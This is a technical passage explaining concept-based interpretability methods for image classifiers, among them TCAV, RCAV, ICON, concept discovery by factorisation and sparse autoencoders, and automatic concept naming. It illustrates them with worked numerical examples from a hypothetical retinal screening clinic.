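In many image networks, a layer's activation is a grid of cells, each with a list of numbers describing roughly one region of the picture. A CAV fitted to the whole grid has a separate set of numbers for each cell. The CAV depends on position if it scores images higher when the concept is in one place than when it is elsewhere.

Nicolson and colleagues check this by calculating the length of each cell's part of the CAV. For example, if there are two cells with two numbers each, a CAV with (0.6, 0.8) in the left cell and (0, 0) in the right has lengths 1 and 0, so the right cell has no effect on the score. When the probe images contained red objects on only one side, the resulting CAVs had most of their length on that side.

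This check requires several CAVs. Individual CAVs for "striped" had uneven patterns that changed with the choice of random images, even though stripes had no fixed place in the probe set. Averaging the CAVs evened out these patterns. The check does not work on vision transformers, although the team found preliminary signs of position dependence there too.

Dependence on position can be useful if it is deliberate. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the CAV for stripes on the left had a high TCAV score, while the one for stripes on the right often scored no differently from random vectors. This difference correctly showed that the network distinguished left from right. For the clinic, dependence on position would be a fault, because a CAV trained mostly on photographs of haemorrhages below the centre of the retina may miss bleeding above it. To avoid this, the clinic can add photographs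 with haemorrhages elsewhere or flip some of the existing ones.

### A skin cancer classifier and its negative images

Nicolson and colleagues then applied their checks to a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer. They used 12 expert-labelled concepts, such as regular and irregular vascular (blood vessel) structures, and added three possible shortcuts: dark corners, dark borders and a ruler in the photograph. For each concept they fitted 30 CAVs from 70 images, each with a different random sample of negative images (those without the concept).

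With random negatives, the separators for medical concepts were right 50–65% of the time on new images, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the team instead used negatives in which experts had marked the structure as absent. Separators for the shortcuts reached 80–90%, perhaps because a black corner is easier to recognise than an irregular blood vessel.

But the better negatives created another problem. The CAV for regular vascular structures was now most similar to the one for irregular vascular structures, its intended opposite. To see how this can happen, suppose activations average (5, 1) for regular structures, (5, −1) for irregular ones and (0, 0) for none. Subtracting the same negatives from both leaves (5, 1) and (5, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 24/26, or about 0.92, because both mostly represent the presence of visible vessels. The actual similarity was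 only 0.11, so the evidence rests on the order of the similarities rather than their size. Still, the vector was not specific enough to justify the name "regular".

The relative CAV of Kim and colleagues may remedy this by using one concept's images as the negatives for another. In the example, subtracting irregular from regular gives (0, 2), which removes the part they share.

Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores, even though the results looked convincing. The TCAV scores for many medical concepts agreed across layers, and irregular structures scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect.

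The shortcut vectors were more trustworthy but supported few firm conclusions. The CAV for dark borders was concentrated at the top of the image. Randomly flipping the probe images improved its accuracy but did little to even out that pattern. There was weak evidence that the classifier responded to dark corners. The ruler concept seemed to push the prediction towards melanoma at one layer and away from it at another, even though the separators at the two layers were almost equally accurate.

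Some random negatives will contain the concept. In the clinic's archive, 20% of photographs show haemorrhages, so a random sample would average 0.8 × (1, −2) + 0.2 × (4, 2) = (1.6, −1.2). Subtracting this from (4, 2) gives a difference of means of (2.4, 3.2), which is shorter than (3, 4) but has the same direction. The test photographs still need correct labels, or the separator will appear worse than it is.

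### How many images the vector needs

Each new random sample of negative images gives a slightly different CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, measured this spread by adding the variances of the vector's entries. They kept the concept images fixed and varied N, the number of random images.

For the difference of means, the result follows from the usual rule for averages. The concept average is constant, and the average of N independent random activations has a variance of T/N, where T is the total variance of a single random activation. If T is 9 in the two-number example, 100 random photographs give a variance of 0.09. The typical error is the square root, 0.3, compared with a vector of length 5. Halving the typical error takes four times as many photographs. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that the variance also falls in proportion to 1/N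 for logistic regression and SVMs once N is large enough, under mild technical conditions.

Their experiments used between 10 and 300 random images (N), with 50 CAVs for each value of N. The table gives values calculated from the curves they fitted for three texture concepts, such as "striped", at one layer of a standard image network.

| Random images (N) | Logistic regression | SVM | Difference of means |
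|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 300 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

If variance fell exactly as 1/N, the last row would be one-thirtieth of the first. The difference of means comes fairly close, but the SVM's variance falls by only about a third. The proof for SVMs may well hold for very large N, but it predicts the variance poorly at sample sizes that a clinic would use. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means with as many random images as the computing budget allows. For stable TCAV scores, they recommend averaging several smaller runs instead.

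They give no universal number of images, because the variance also depends on the layer and the network. The clinic can find its own number by fitting, say, 20 CAVs with different random samples and increasing N until the CAVs agree closely enough.

Holding the concept images fixed leaves out the variation from choosing other photographs of haemorrhages. *α-TCAV* (2026) treats both groups as random, and Schnoor and colleagues give the corresponding formula for the difference of means. If both groups vary equally, the total variance is T/n + T/N, where n is the number of concept images. With 200 photographs in each group, that is T/100. Using all 800 of the clinic's photographs without haemorrhages lowers it to T/160, but adding more of them can't bring it below T/200. To go lower, the clinic needs more photographs of haemorrhages, which are the ones that take graders' time.

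Larger samples do not correct a badly chosen comparison. If the negatives are mostly healthy eyes, adding more images will make the vector in the example converge on (0.6, 0.8), and a typical eye with only microaneurysms will still score 1.6.

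## Measuring how much the prediction depends on a concept

A CAV gives the direction of "more haemorrhage" in a layer's activations, but the classifier's prediction may not depend on that direction. Kim and colleagues measure the dependence by moving an image's activation a tiny distance along the CAV and calculating how fast the logit changes. Let h(a) again be the logit for an activation a, and scale the CAV v to length 1. The conceptual sensitivity S is the value that [h(a + εv) − h(a)]/ε approaches as the step ε shrinks towards zero. It equals the dot product of the logit's gradient and the CAV, ∇h(a) · v. A small step towards the concept raises the logit if S is positive and lowers it if S is negative.

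In the two-number layer, the haemorrhage CAV is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the gradient at one patient's photograph is (2, −1). The sensitivity is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, so a step of 0.1 along the CAV raises the logit by about 0.04. At a second patient's photograph, the gradient is (1, −1) and the sensitivity is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the same step lowers the logit by about 0.02.

A sensitivity of 0.4 is small for the first photograph, where the highest possible value is the length of the gradient, √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24. The logit would respond far more strongly to a step in some other direction, which might correspond to blur or to something nobody has named.

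Another concept, microaneurysms, has the CAV (0.8, 0.6). Its cosine similarity to the haemorrhage CAV is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so the two vectors are only about 16 degrees apart. A different choice of probe images could easily tilt either of them by a few degrees. On the first photograph, the sensitivity to microaneurysms is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, two and a half times the value for haemorrhages. On the second photograph, even the sign differs, with −0.2 for haemorrhages and 0.2 for microaneurysms. Because the CAVs are so close, these differences don't show that microaneurysms matter more, and the clinic cannot tell from the scores which of the two findings the classifier responds to.

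### From one photograph to a class

The TCAV ("testing with CAVs") score is the share of a class's images with positive sensitivity. If the clinic calculates S for 50 photographs labelled "refer" and finds 41 positive values, the score is 41/50 = 0.82.

The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, not their sizes. If the 41 positive sensitivities were all 0.001 and the nine negative ones were all −5, the score would still be 0.82, although the average sensitivity would be about −0.9. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could take size into account, but they chose this one because it is easy to interpret for a whole class.

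A score of 0.82 doesn't justify the sentence in the patient's letter. The patient's photograph may be one of the nine with a negative sensitivity. Even a positive sensitivity wouldn't be enough, because it only describes what would happen if the activation moved towards "more haemorrhage". A photograph can have one without showing any blood. For example, a blurred photograph of a healthy eye with the gradient (2, −1) has a sensitivity to haemorrhages of 0.4 and adds one to the count, but the classifier cannot have referred this patient because of haemorrhages, since the eye has none.

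The clinic could therefore report the TCAV score when describing the classifier, for example as "for 82% of referred patients' photographs, a slight move towards haemorrhage raises the referral score". For the letter, it would need at least the sensitivity for that patient's photograph and evidence that the photograph shows a haemorrhage.

### Testing a score against chance

Any set of pictures yields a CAV and therefore a TCAV score. To filter out meaningless scores, Kim and colleagues fit the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random images. They then use a two-sided t-test to compare the average score with 0.5, the value for a concept with no consistent effect, and discard the concept if the difference could easily be chance. In one network, "dotted" had a high score for the class "zebra" at one layer, but the test removed it.

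The t statistic is (m − 0.5)/(s/√n), where m is the average score, s the standard deviation of the scores and n the number of runs. Suppose m is 0.52 and s is 0.1. Then t is about 0.9 with 20 runs, which is not significant, and about 4.5 with 500 runs, which is highly significant. The analyst chooses the number of runs, so a significant result may mean only that there were enough runs to detect a trivial effect.

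A more serious problem is that the concept images stay the same in every run and only the random images change. Suppose someone picks 30 photographs from the clinic's archive at random and calls them a concept. The archive's average activation is (1.6, −1.2), and the average of these 30 happens to be (1.8, −1.3). If each batch of random images is large, every run produces a CAV close to the direction of (0.2, −0.1). Both gradients in the example, (2, −1) and (1, −1), give a positive sensitivity in that direction. If the other photographs have similar gradients, the TCAV score will be close to 1 in every run, and the t-test will give a significant result for a meaningless concept.

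Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, found this kind of error in a network trained on everyday photographs. They tested concepts that seemed unrelated to the class, such as colours for "apron" and textures for "great white shark". The t-test found a significant effect every time, so it ruled out none of these concepts. Some of the results may have been correct, because the concepts were unrelated only in the researchers' judgement, and a network might well use colour to recognise an apron.

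Pfau and colleagues replace the t-test with a permutation test. It shuffles the labels that mark which images show the concept, fits a CAV to the shuffled labels, and repeats this several hundred times. The p-value is the share of shuffled CAVs whose TCAV score is at least as far from 0.5 as the real CAV's score. If 10 of 500 shuffled CAVs reach that distance, p is 0.02. On the same pairs, the permutation test gave false positives in 5% of cases for colours and 13% for textures, and in none after correcting for the number of tests. Pfau and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tests to the scores of meaningless vectors, which vary more than the t-test assumes and are not normally distributed.

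Neither test can detect entanglement. If the haemorrhage CAV mainly responds to microaneurysms, it will do so in every run and will easily outscore the shuffled CAVs. The score also depends on which images the analyst chooses, so an analyst who wants a particular result can manipulate it.

### Captions, heatmaps and retinal photographs

Kim and colleagues first tested TCAV on two widely used image networks. Many results matched common sense, such as high scores for red in fire engines and stripes in zebras. Others revealed biases, such as a high score for the concept "female" in the class "apron". But a result that matches expectations is weak evidence for the method, so they also created a test case whose answer they roughly knew.

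They collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption on each picture. In one version of the dataset, the caption always named the right class. In the others, a random word replaced the right caption in a set share of the pictures, up to all of them. They trained one network on each of the four versions and tested it on pictures without captions. A network that relied on the caption should do badly on these, while one that relied on the rest of the picture should do about as well as before. They computed the CAV for a caption from images in which they kept the caption and shuffled all other pixels.

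For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the picture rose with accuracy on the uncaptioned images. This is good evidence that TCAV can distinguish two very different sources of information. But a caption and a cucumber look nothing alike and occupy separate parts of the image, so the experiment does not show that TCAV can separate haemorrhages from microaneurysms.

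The team then asked 50 people recruited online to judge the same question from heatmaps. Each participant saw four pictures at a time with their heatmaps, all from one network, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Participants correctly identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The study shows that these heatmaps were hard to read, but it doesn't directly compare them with TCAV, because no participant had to interpret a TCAV score.

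The medical test used a classifier that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 (none) to 4 (proliferative, the highest grade). For level 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs doctors look for at that level and a low score to an irrelevant one. For level 1, microaneurysms, a typical sign of that level, scored high, but so did a group of aneurysms more typical of level 2. The classifier often graded level 1 eyes as level 2, possibly because it gave those aneurysms too much weight. The doctor who advised the team said she would like to make the model give them less weight at level 1.

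This may be the most realistic use of the score in a clinic, because it gave an expert a specific suspicion about a known error. To confirm that suspicion, someone would have to change the aneurysms in the images, or their representation in the network, and see whether the grade fell. The result also applies to a whole grade, so it would not explain why the classifier gave level 2 to one eye.

### Scores that stay unstable

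Using more random images makes the CAV and the sensitivity of each photograph more stable. But Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score stayed about the same in most of their experiments. They attribute this to borderline images, whose true sensitivity is zero or close to it.

In the earlier example of an unused concept, the logit was 0.8a₁ − 0.6a₂, so every photograph had the gradient (0.8, −0.6), and the sensitivity along (0.6, 0.8) was exactly zero. In practice, the fitted CAV will differ slightly from that direction. If it is (0.61, 0.79), every photograph has a sensitivity of about 0.014 and the TCAV score is 1. If it is (0.59, 0.81), every sensitivity is about −0.014 and the score is 0. Using more random images reduces the error, but the score depends only on the sign of the sensitivity, so it is still 0 or 1 however small the error is. The clinic could run the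 same analysis twice and conclude the first time that haemorrhages always favour referral and the second time that they never do.

Wenkmann and Garreau divided 2,000 random images into separate batches, fitted one CAV per batch, and averaged the TCAV scores. The variance of the average fell roughly in proportion to the number of batches, so they recommend averaging several smaller runs.

*α-TCAV* (2026) disputes this advice. Dividing the images makes each CAV less accurate, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. Suppose a photograph's true sensitivity equals the standard error of an estimate made with all the images. If the errors are normally distributed, a CAV fitted to all the images gives the right sign 84% of the time. With ten batches, the standard error is √10 times as large, and each CAV gives the right sign only 62% of the time. The averaged score varies less between repetitions,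 but it understates the effect.

The proposed remedy replaces the yes-or-no count with a graded one. For each photograph, the method estimates τ, the standard error of S due to uncertainty in the CAV. The photograph contributes Φ(S/τ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose the errors in the haemorrhage CAV's numbers are independent, each with a standard error of 0.1. For the gradient (2, −1), τ is 0.1 × √5, or about 0.22, and the sensitivity of 0.4 contributes Φ(1.79) = 0.96. For the gradient (1, −1), τ is about 0.14, and the sensitivity of −0.2 contributes Φ(−1.41) = 0.08. A photograph with zero sensitivity contributes 0.5, and a tiny error in the CAV hardly changes this.

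If the errors are normally distributed and the analyst has no prior opinion, Φ(S/τ) is the probability that the photograph's true sensitivity is positive. A more cautious setting uses a single CAV but gives the same average result as dividing the images into batches. For a neutral concept, the mathematical model predicts about a third less variance with a single CAV than with batches.

The team tested both settings on bird photographs, with ten attributes, ten species and three networks. They fitted the CAVs 250 times for each combination, using 40, 160 or 400 images in total. The ordinary TCAV score was the least stable for every number of images, and the cautious setting was the most stable. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so the graded count mainly corrects how certain the scores look.

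The same experiment shows a limit of the remedy. Bird attributes are more common in some species than in others, so a CAV fitted to all the birds together partly captures species. Comparing birds with and without an attribute within each species often gave a considerably different share of positive sensitivities. Similarly, if most of the clinic's haemorrhage photographs came from older patients, a graded count would give a stable, well-calibrated score for a mixture of bleeding and age.

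### Taking a larger step

The gradient describes an infinitely small step, so the sensitivity can have the wrong sign for a change as large as adding haemorrhages. Suppose the logit is h(a) = 2 × max(0, a₂) − 0.5a₁, so the second number matters only when it is positive. The average photograph without haemorrhages has the activation (1, −2). The gradient there is (−0.5, 0), and the sensitivity along the CAV (0.6, 0.8) is −0.3, which suggests that haemorrhages count against referral. But a step of length 5 along the CAV leads to (4, 2), the average activation with haemorrhages, and raises the logit from −0.5 to 2 and the probability of "refer" from about 0.38 to 0.88.

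Pfau and colleagues' method, RCAV (Robust Concept Activation Vectors), takes such a step by adding a fixed multiple of the CAV to an image's activation and running the rest of the network. The resulting change in the probability of the class is the image's score. The score for a class is the share of images whose probability does not fall, minus 0.5, so zero means no consistent effect. The method allows for nonlinearity in the later layers, but it still assumes that the concept corresponds to a single direction at the chosen layer.

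To check the scores for single images, the team altered the images. In one test, on microscope slides of lymph nodes, they increased the contrast of cancerous tissue in the training data so that the network could learn contrast as a clue. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3%, which is almost invisible, and recorded how much the prediction changed. Given two random images, RCAV identified the one whose prediction changed more 92% of the time. TCAV's sensitivities did so 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second test, with textures printed on pictures of clothing, RCAV was right 64% of the time and TCAV 53%.

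These results are strong evidence against using a gradient to explain one patient's referral. RCAV did much better on contrast, which affects the whole image, than on textures, and a haemorrhage is a local detail that may be even harder. The tests also concerned how images rank by sensitivity to a concept, so a high RCAV score means that this image is probably more sensitive to the concept than most others, but not that the concept caused the prediction.

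The user also has to choose the length of the step. Pfau and colleagues used 10 throughout and report that results changed little between 1 and 10, but suitable lengths depend on the size of a layer's activations. In the example, a step of 5 is the distance between the two group averages. The same step from (4, 2), where there are already haemorrhages, leads to (7, 6), which may be unlike the activation of any real photograph, and the clinic learns little from the network's response there.

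In the patient's letter, "because of haemorrhages" implies that the referral score would have been lower without them, so a step in the opposite direction is more useful. From (4, 2), a step of −5 leads to (1, −2), and the logit falls from 2 to −0.5. The gradient at (4, 2) is (−0.5, 2), which gives a sensitivity of 1.3 and a predicted fall of 6.5. The gradient has the right sign this time, but the predicted fall is more than twice the actual fall of 2.5. Taking the step gives a better estimate, but the estimate still depends on the quality of the CAV, since a step along an entangled vector also removes some microaneurysms.

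### Scoring correlated concepts together

TCAV and RCAV test one concept at a time, so two concepts that usually occur together can both receive credit for the same effect. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) scores all the listed concepts jointly. Each score measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations the concept accounts for, given the other concepts and the correct class, whereas TCAV and RCAV measure sensitivity.

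The ICON method first looks for a weighted sum of the concept labels and a weighted sum of the activation's numbers that vary together as strongly as possible. It subtracts what this pair explains and looks for the next pair, stopping when a new pair adds less than 1%. Within each pair, it then divides the explained variation among the concepts. It starts with the concept with the largest weight, which gets all the variation it can explain, and each later concept gets only what it adds. The variation that the concepts together can't explain is a separate share, and all the shares at a layer add up to 1.

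Suppose haemorrhages alone explain 60% of the variation in one such pair, microaneurysms alone explain 50%, and the two together explain 63%. If haemorrhages have the larger weight, they receive 60% and microaneurysms 3%. In the opposite order, microaneurysms would receive 50% and haemorrhages 13%. The data don't determine how to divide the 47% that the two findings share. Rane and colleagues assign it to the concept with the larger weight because they want few false alarms, and they acknowledge that this is a convention. If the classifier used both findings about equally, ICON could still assign almost nothing to one of them.

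They first tested ICON on computer-drawn images in which they controlled what caused what. Of 100 concepts, only 15 affected the images, and many of the others were correlated with those 15. Across 90 trained networks, the error in the layer just before the logit was 0.22 for ICON and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods, on a scale from 0 (perfect match) to 1 (complete disagreement). At the logit, a standard regression measure did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15. When the correlation of the irrelevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned them rose at least eightfold, while ICON's figure rose by at most a fifth. The correct answers were shares of a layer's variation, which is what ICON estimates, so CAVs and probes were at some disadvantage, as the team acknowledges.

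A second test used skin photographs with an added microscope-lens mark, which one network had never seen in training. For that network, ICON assigned the mark less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, even when the mark and melanoma almost always occurred together in the test images. Probes assigned it as much as 12%, and the scores based on TCAV also stayed high. Rane and colleagues count these results as false positives. I am less sure that the TCAV scores are, because a network can react to a mark that it never learned to use. For example, a dark ring around a mole might raise the melanoma logit because it resembles something else.

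The brain-scan experiments are closer to the clinic's situation, since nobody knew the answer in advance. One network separated binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. At the logit, ICON attributed more of the variation to sex than to any other concept, and almost none to drinking once it had accounted for sex. A linear probe also pointed to drinking and several health measures. When the team retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The original network therefore seems to have learned mostly the participants' sex.

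A second network estimated age from brain scans. ICON attributed about 77% of the variation in the network's predictions to actual age and less than 1% to all the other concepts together. The probe's highest-ranked concepts after age included employment status and sex, but ICON put both close to zero. Only three of eight concepts passed a statistical test of whether the prediction depended on them beyond age and the other leading concepts. These were the three that ICON had ranked highest after age.

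To use ICON, the clinic would need photographs labelled for every concept on its list, including blur. In the simulations, the error stopped falling at about 250 images, which is feasible for the clinic. It should check several layers, because a concept can account for much of the variation in an early layer and none in the logit. Even at the logit, the result is a statistical association, and Rane and colleagues recommend confirming it with a separate test. ICON doesn't score individual photographs, so it can help the clinic decide which concepts its letters may mention, but not which one to mention in a particular patient's letter.

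For the age network, the unexplained share was about 22% of the variation in the predictions. A large share may mean that the list lacks a concept the classifier uses, or that the network represents a listed concept in a way that a linear method cannot capture. ICON cannot distinguish between these two cases, and it does not indicate what a missing concept might be.

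## Discovering a classifier's own concepts and naming them

Discovery methods look for concepts missing from the clinic's list by searching the classifier's activations for recurring patterns. A person or another model then tries to name each pattern. These methods can find a pattern for blur even if nobody at the clinic suspected blur.

A CAV has a name from the start because someone chose photographs of, say, haemorrhages to define it, but the vector may not match that name. A discovered pattern comes from the classifier but has no name. Researchers usually present it as a set of image patches in which the pattern is strong. An engineer who looks at twenty hazy patches will probably think of blur, but the patient with the letter gets only a word, and if that word is wrong, so is the explanation, even if the method found the pattern accurately.

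### Finding patterns in the activations

*FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) traces automatic discovery to ACE, a 2019 method. ACE cuts the images of one class into segments of similar pixels, computes the activation for each segment, and groups segments with similar activations. Each group is a candidate concept. For the class "refer", one group might contain dark red spots and another pieces of blood vessel. Cutting the images often introduces artefacts, and a group may have little to do with the prediction.

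Two later methods, ICE (2021) and CRAFT (2023), replace the grouping with non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows one patch to contain several concepts in different amounts. Let A be a table of activations with one row per image patch and one column per number. The method looks for two smaller tables, U and W, whose product UWᵀ is close to A. It minimises

½‖A − UWᵀ‖², with no negative numbers in U or W,

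where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Each column of W is a pattern of activation, and each row of U gives the amounts of the patterns in one patch. Because nothing is negative, patterns can add up but can't cancel each other out.

Suppose a layer produces three numbers, and the activations for three patches of retina are (6, 0, 3), (0, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2). Two patterns, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), reproduce them exactly. The first patch's activations are three times the first pattern, the second's are twice the second pattern, and the third's are the sum of the two patterns. If the first patch shows blood, the second blur and the third both, the clinic can name the second pattern "blur" even though it never listed blur as a concept.

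The example works because two of the patches each contain only one pattern. If every patch contained some of both, other pairs of patterns would fit equally well. Haemorrhages and microaneurysms often occur in the same eyes, so one discovered pattern could easily represent a mixture of the two. The analyst must also choose the number of patterns, often 25 per class.

CRAFT finds patterns by factorising the activations of image crops, and it can split a pattern into smaller ones. It ranks the patterns by varying their amounts and measuring how much of the resulting variation in the output comes from each.

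### Preserving the prediction

A factorisation can reproduce the activations closely and still lose information that the prediction depends on. Suppose the logit for "refer" is 2, which gives a probability of 0.88, and one number in the activation has a weight of 20 in the logit. If the reconstruction makes that number 0.1 too small, the logit falls to 0 and the probability to 0.5. An error of 1 in a number with a weight of 0 adds 100 times as much to the squared error but leaves the prediction unchanged.

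The FACE method therefore adds a second term:

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ KL(p‖q).

Here p is the set of class probabilities the classifier computes from the original activations, and q is the set it computes from the reconstruction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q), is the sum of p ln(p/q) over the classes, and it is zero if p and q are identical. In the example it is 0.88 ln(0.88/0.5) + 0.12 ln(0.12/0.5), or about 0.33. The weight λ determines how much the divergence counts.

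Bhusal and colleagues compared the methods on ten classes of everyday photographs, using only images that the classifier had labelled correctly. With a standard network, the average divergence was 0.36 for ICE, 0.24 for CRAFT and 0.22 for FACE. With a smaller network, FACE's advantage over CRAFT was larger (0.22 against 0.40). On a separate dataset, the classifier recognised all of the original "train" images but only 40% of them from CRAFT's reconstructions.

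Whether the added term produced this improvement is less clear. The team set λ to 10⁻⁵ for everyday photographs. In an appendix table, where the divergences are somewhat higher overall, the divergence is 0.302 for every λ from 10⁻²⁵, which practically switches the term off, to 10⁻⁵. Raising λ to 0.1 increased the divergence to 0.420, the opposite of the intended effect. Much of FACE's advantage on these photographs may come from other details of how it fits the two tables.

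### Sparse autoencoders

Factorisation usually describes one class at a time with a few dozen patterns, whereas a sparse autoencoder can describe all classes with thousands. The autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation a from u, a much longer list of numbers with only a few nonzero entries. An encoder computes u from a and keeps only the K largest entries. A decoder multiplies each of these entries by its own learned pattern and adds the results. Training minimises the squared difference between this sum and a. Each pattern is a candidate concept, and because few can be active at once, each may represent something more specific than a single neuron does.

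*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) builds such an autoencoder into the classifier. Its dictionary contains 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, usually with at most 32 active at any one place in the image. The later layers receive only the activation rebuilt from these concepts, so every prediction is computed from them. The classifier is a B-cos network, whose layers compute weighted sums with weights that depend on the input, so each logit exactly equals the sum of the concepts' contributions. For one photograph of a school bus, a concept for yellow contributed 4.3% of the "school bus" logit.

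The exact sum is an advantage over a factorisation, which leaves an error. But the weights depend on the input, so removing yellow would also change the contributions of other concepts, and the logit might not fall by exactly 4.3%. FaCT also explains a modified classifier. On everyday photographs, inserting the autoencoder lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points, but a clinic that uses an ordinary network would first have to replace it with a B-cos network.

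### From patches to words

People who can see the patches do not always recognise the concept. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues showed 38 volunteers ten images per concept and asked them to rate its interpretability from 1 to 5. FaCT's concepts scored much higher than the network's individual channels. People found some concepts from an early layer hard to interpret from the images alone. Highlighting the relevant pixels raised the ratings of these concepts by about half a point on average, and by three points for one background pattern. A reader without the image has neither the ten examples nor the highlighting.

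The oldest automatic naming method is Network Dissection (2017), or NetDissect, which labelled the same neuron "pool table" with one probe dataset and "horse" with another. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found concepts for a ship's mast and the blaze on a dog's face that did not match the labelled parts in a widely used dataset. A method restricted to those labels would have to give such a concept a different name or none.

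A vision-language model allows a much larger vocabulary. CLIP-Dissect (2023) runs a set of images through the classifier and records how active a concept is in each. It also uses CLIP, a vision-language model, to score every candidate word against the same images. It then names the concept with the word whose scores most closely match the concept's activity across the images.

FaCT tested automatic concept naming on a basketball photograph that the network had classified as volleyball. Four concepts contributed to both classes. The researchers described them as a ball, jerseys, a man in a sports shirt, and limbs, while the automatic names were "balls", "jerseys", "rugby" and "flexible". Two further concepts, one for each class, were named "volleyball" and "basketball". Each name was the best of the top three words for its concept, so a fully automatic system could do worse.

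In words alone, the explanation would be "volleyball, because of balls, jerseys, rugby, flexible and volleyball". "Rugby" probably fitted the scores because rugby players wear similar shirts, but a reader who cannot see the photograph may imagine a rugby match. That reader learns almost nothing from "flexible", and "volleyball" just repeats the prediction.

### Choosing the names before the patterns

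*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, by Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), reverses the order with a method called language-anchored decomposition, or LAD. A language model writes 25 short phrases for each class. CLIP then scores each phrase at every point of a grid over the image, with a small red circle marking the point. The scores fill a table S, which replaces U, so LAD only has to find the patterns. It does this by minimising ½‖A − SWᵀ‖² with no negative numbers in W. In the retinal example, LAD would take CLIP's scores for "blood" and "haze" as the amounts in each patch and find the patterns that fit them best.

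For a new image, LAD keeps the patterns fixed and estimates their amounts from the classifier's activation, without using CLIP. Akash and colleagues consider this a strength because the amounts then depend on the classifier. It also weakens the link between a pattern and its name. A pattern fitted to the phrase "bright exudate flecks" may represent something else that was common at the same points, but it will still have that name in every later explanation.

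Another problem with LAD is that it again relies on a list. For a classifier of eye diseases, the team used phrases for attributes of each disease, such as "vascular dilation". Such a list would include blur only if somebody had thought to add it.

The percentages that LAD prints beside its concept names combine the size of a pattern with its amounts in the image, so they give the pattern's share of the reconstructed activation. The formula does not include the logit, so a concept with 40% could have no effect on "refer" if the later layers did not use it.

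### Naming what led to one prediction

A photograph shows many things that the classifier doesn't use. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) gives the example of a cat photographed among cushions. An earlier method, Text-To-Concept (2023), translates the classifier's whole activation into CLIP's format and finds the closest phrase, which for this photograph was "cushions" even though the classifier predicted "cat". Related work divides the activation into contributions from different parts of the network and matches each to directions that represent text, but Yamauchi and colleagues object that it also starts from the whole image.

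Their own method, TEXTER, scores each unit's contribution to the prediction by multiplying its activation by the average gradient of the logit along a straight path from an activation of zero to the actual one. A unit with an activation of 3 and an average gradient of 0.4 scores 1.2. TEXTER takes the six highest-scoring units and generates an artificial picture that activates them strongly. It then translates the activation for this picture into CLIP's format and compares it with about 130 phrases for the predicted class, 100 written by a language model and 30 by a vision-language model given the photograph. For the cat, TEXTER returned "whisker spots".

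The team checked the artificial pictures by running them through the classifier. A standard network gave 92% of them the same class as the original photograph. With a vision transformer, only 11% got the same class, but this rose to 99% when TEXTER selected units of a sparse autoencoder instead of the network's own units. With another network, using the autoencoder lowered the share from 79% to 48%.

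This check shows that the artificial picture contains something typical of the predicted class, but the classifier may have responded to something else in the original photograph. Most networks were on average more confident about the artificial pictures than about the originals, so the artificial pictures may exaggerate what is typical of a class.

One classifier's error shows why this matters to a reader without the image. The classifier mistook a water snake for a stick insect, and TEXTER explained the prediction with "slender antennae" and "slender body segments". The researchers suggest that the classifier took twigs in the background for an insect's limbs. That may be right, but someone with only the words would believe that the photograph showed antennae. Similarly, if a classifier predicted "refer" for a blurred photograph of a healthy eye, TEXTER could return a sign of disease, because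 most of its phrases for "refer" would be such signs.

In the main comparison, TEXTER's phrases matched the artificial pictures better than Text-To-Concept's did, as expected, since TEXTER selects its phrases to match them. The researchers acknowledge that such scores don't measure what caused the prediction. They also tested the phrases on 100 photographs, using another model to locate the region that fitted each phrase. They gradually added these regions to a blank image or removed them from the photograph, and measured the average score for the class. With a standard network, adding regions gave 0.490 for TEXTER, 0.481 for Text-To-Concept and 0.482 for random phrases. Removing them, where lower is better, gave 0.280, 0.308 and 0.300. TEXTER also did best on the other four networks, mostly by a few hundredths.

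The result favours TEXTER, but the margins are small and the paper gives no error estimates. The test also evaluates the image regions that the words refer to more than the words themselves. Yamauchi and colleagues point out that "cat body" and "striped pattern" can cover largely the same pixels. In a retina, "haemorrhage" and "dark spot" could cover exactly the same pixels, though only the first is a reason to see a specialist.

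### Inserting and deleting concepts

Bhusal et al. and Akash et al. test discovered concepts by changing them inside the network. In a deletion test, the researcher sets the amount of the most important concept to zero and runs the rest of the network, then also removes the next concept in the ranking, and so on. If there are four concepts and accuracy falls from 100% to 40%, 20%, 0% and 0%, the area under the curve of accuracy against the fraction of concepts removed is 0.275. The deletion score is the area above the curve, 0.725. A high score means that the prediction fails quickly without the top concepts.

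An insertion test starts from a blank activation and adds the concepts in the same order. If accuracy rises from 0% to 80%, then to 100%, and stays there, the insertion score is the area under the curve, 0.825. A high score means a few concepts are enough to restore the prediction.

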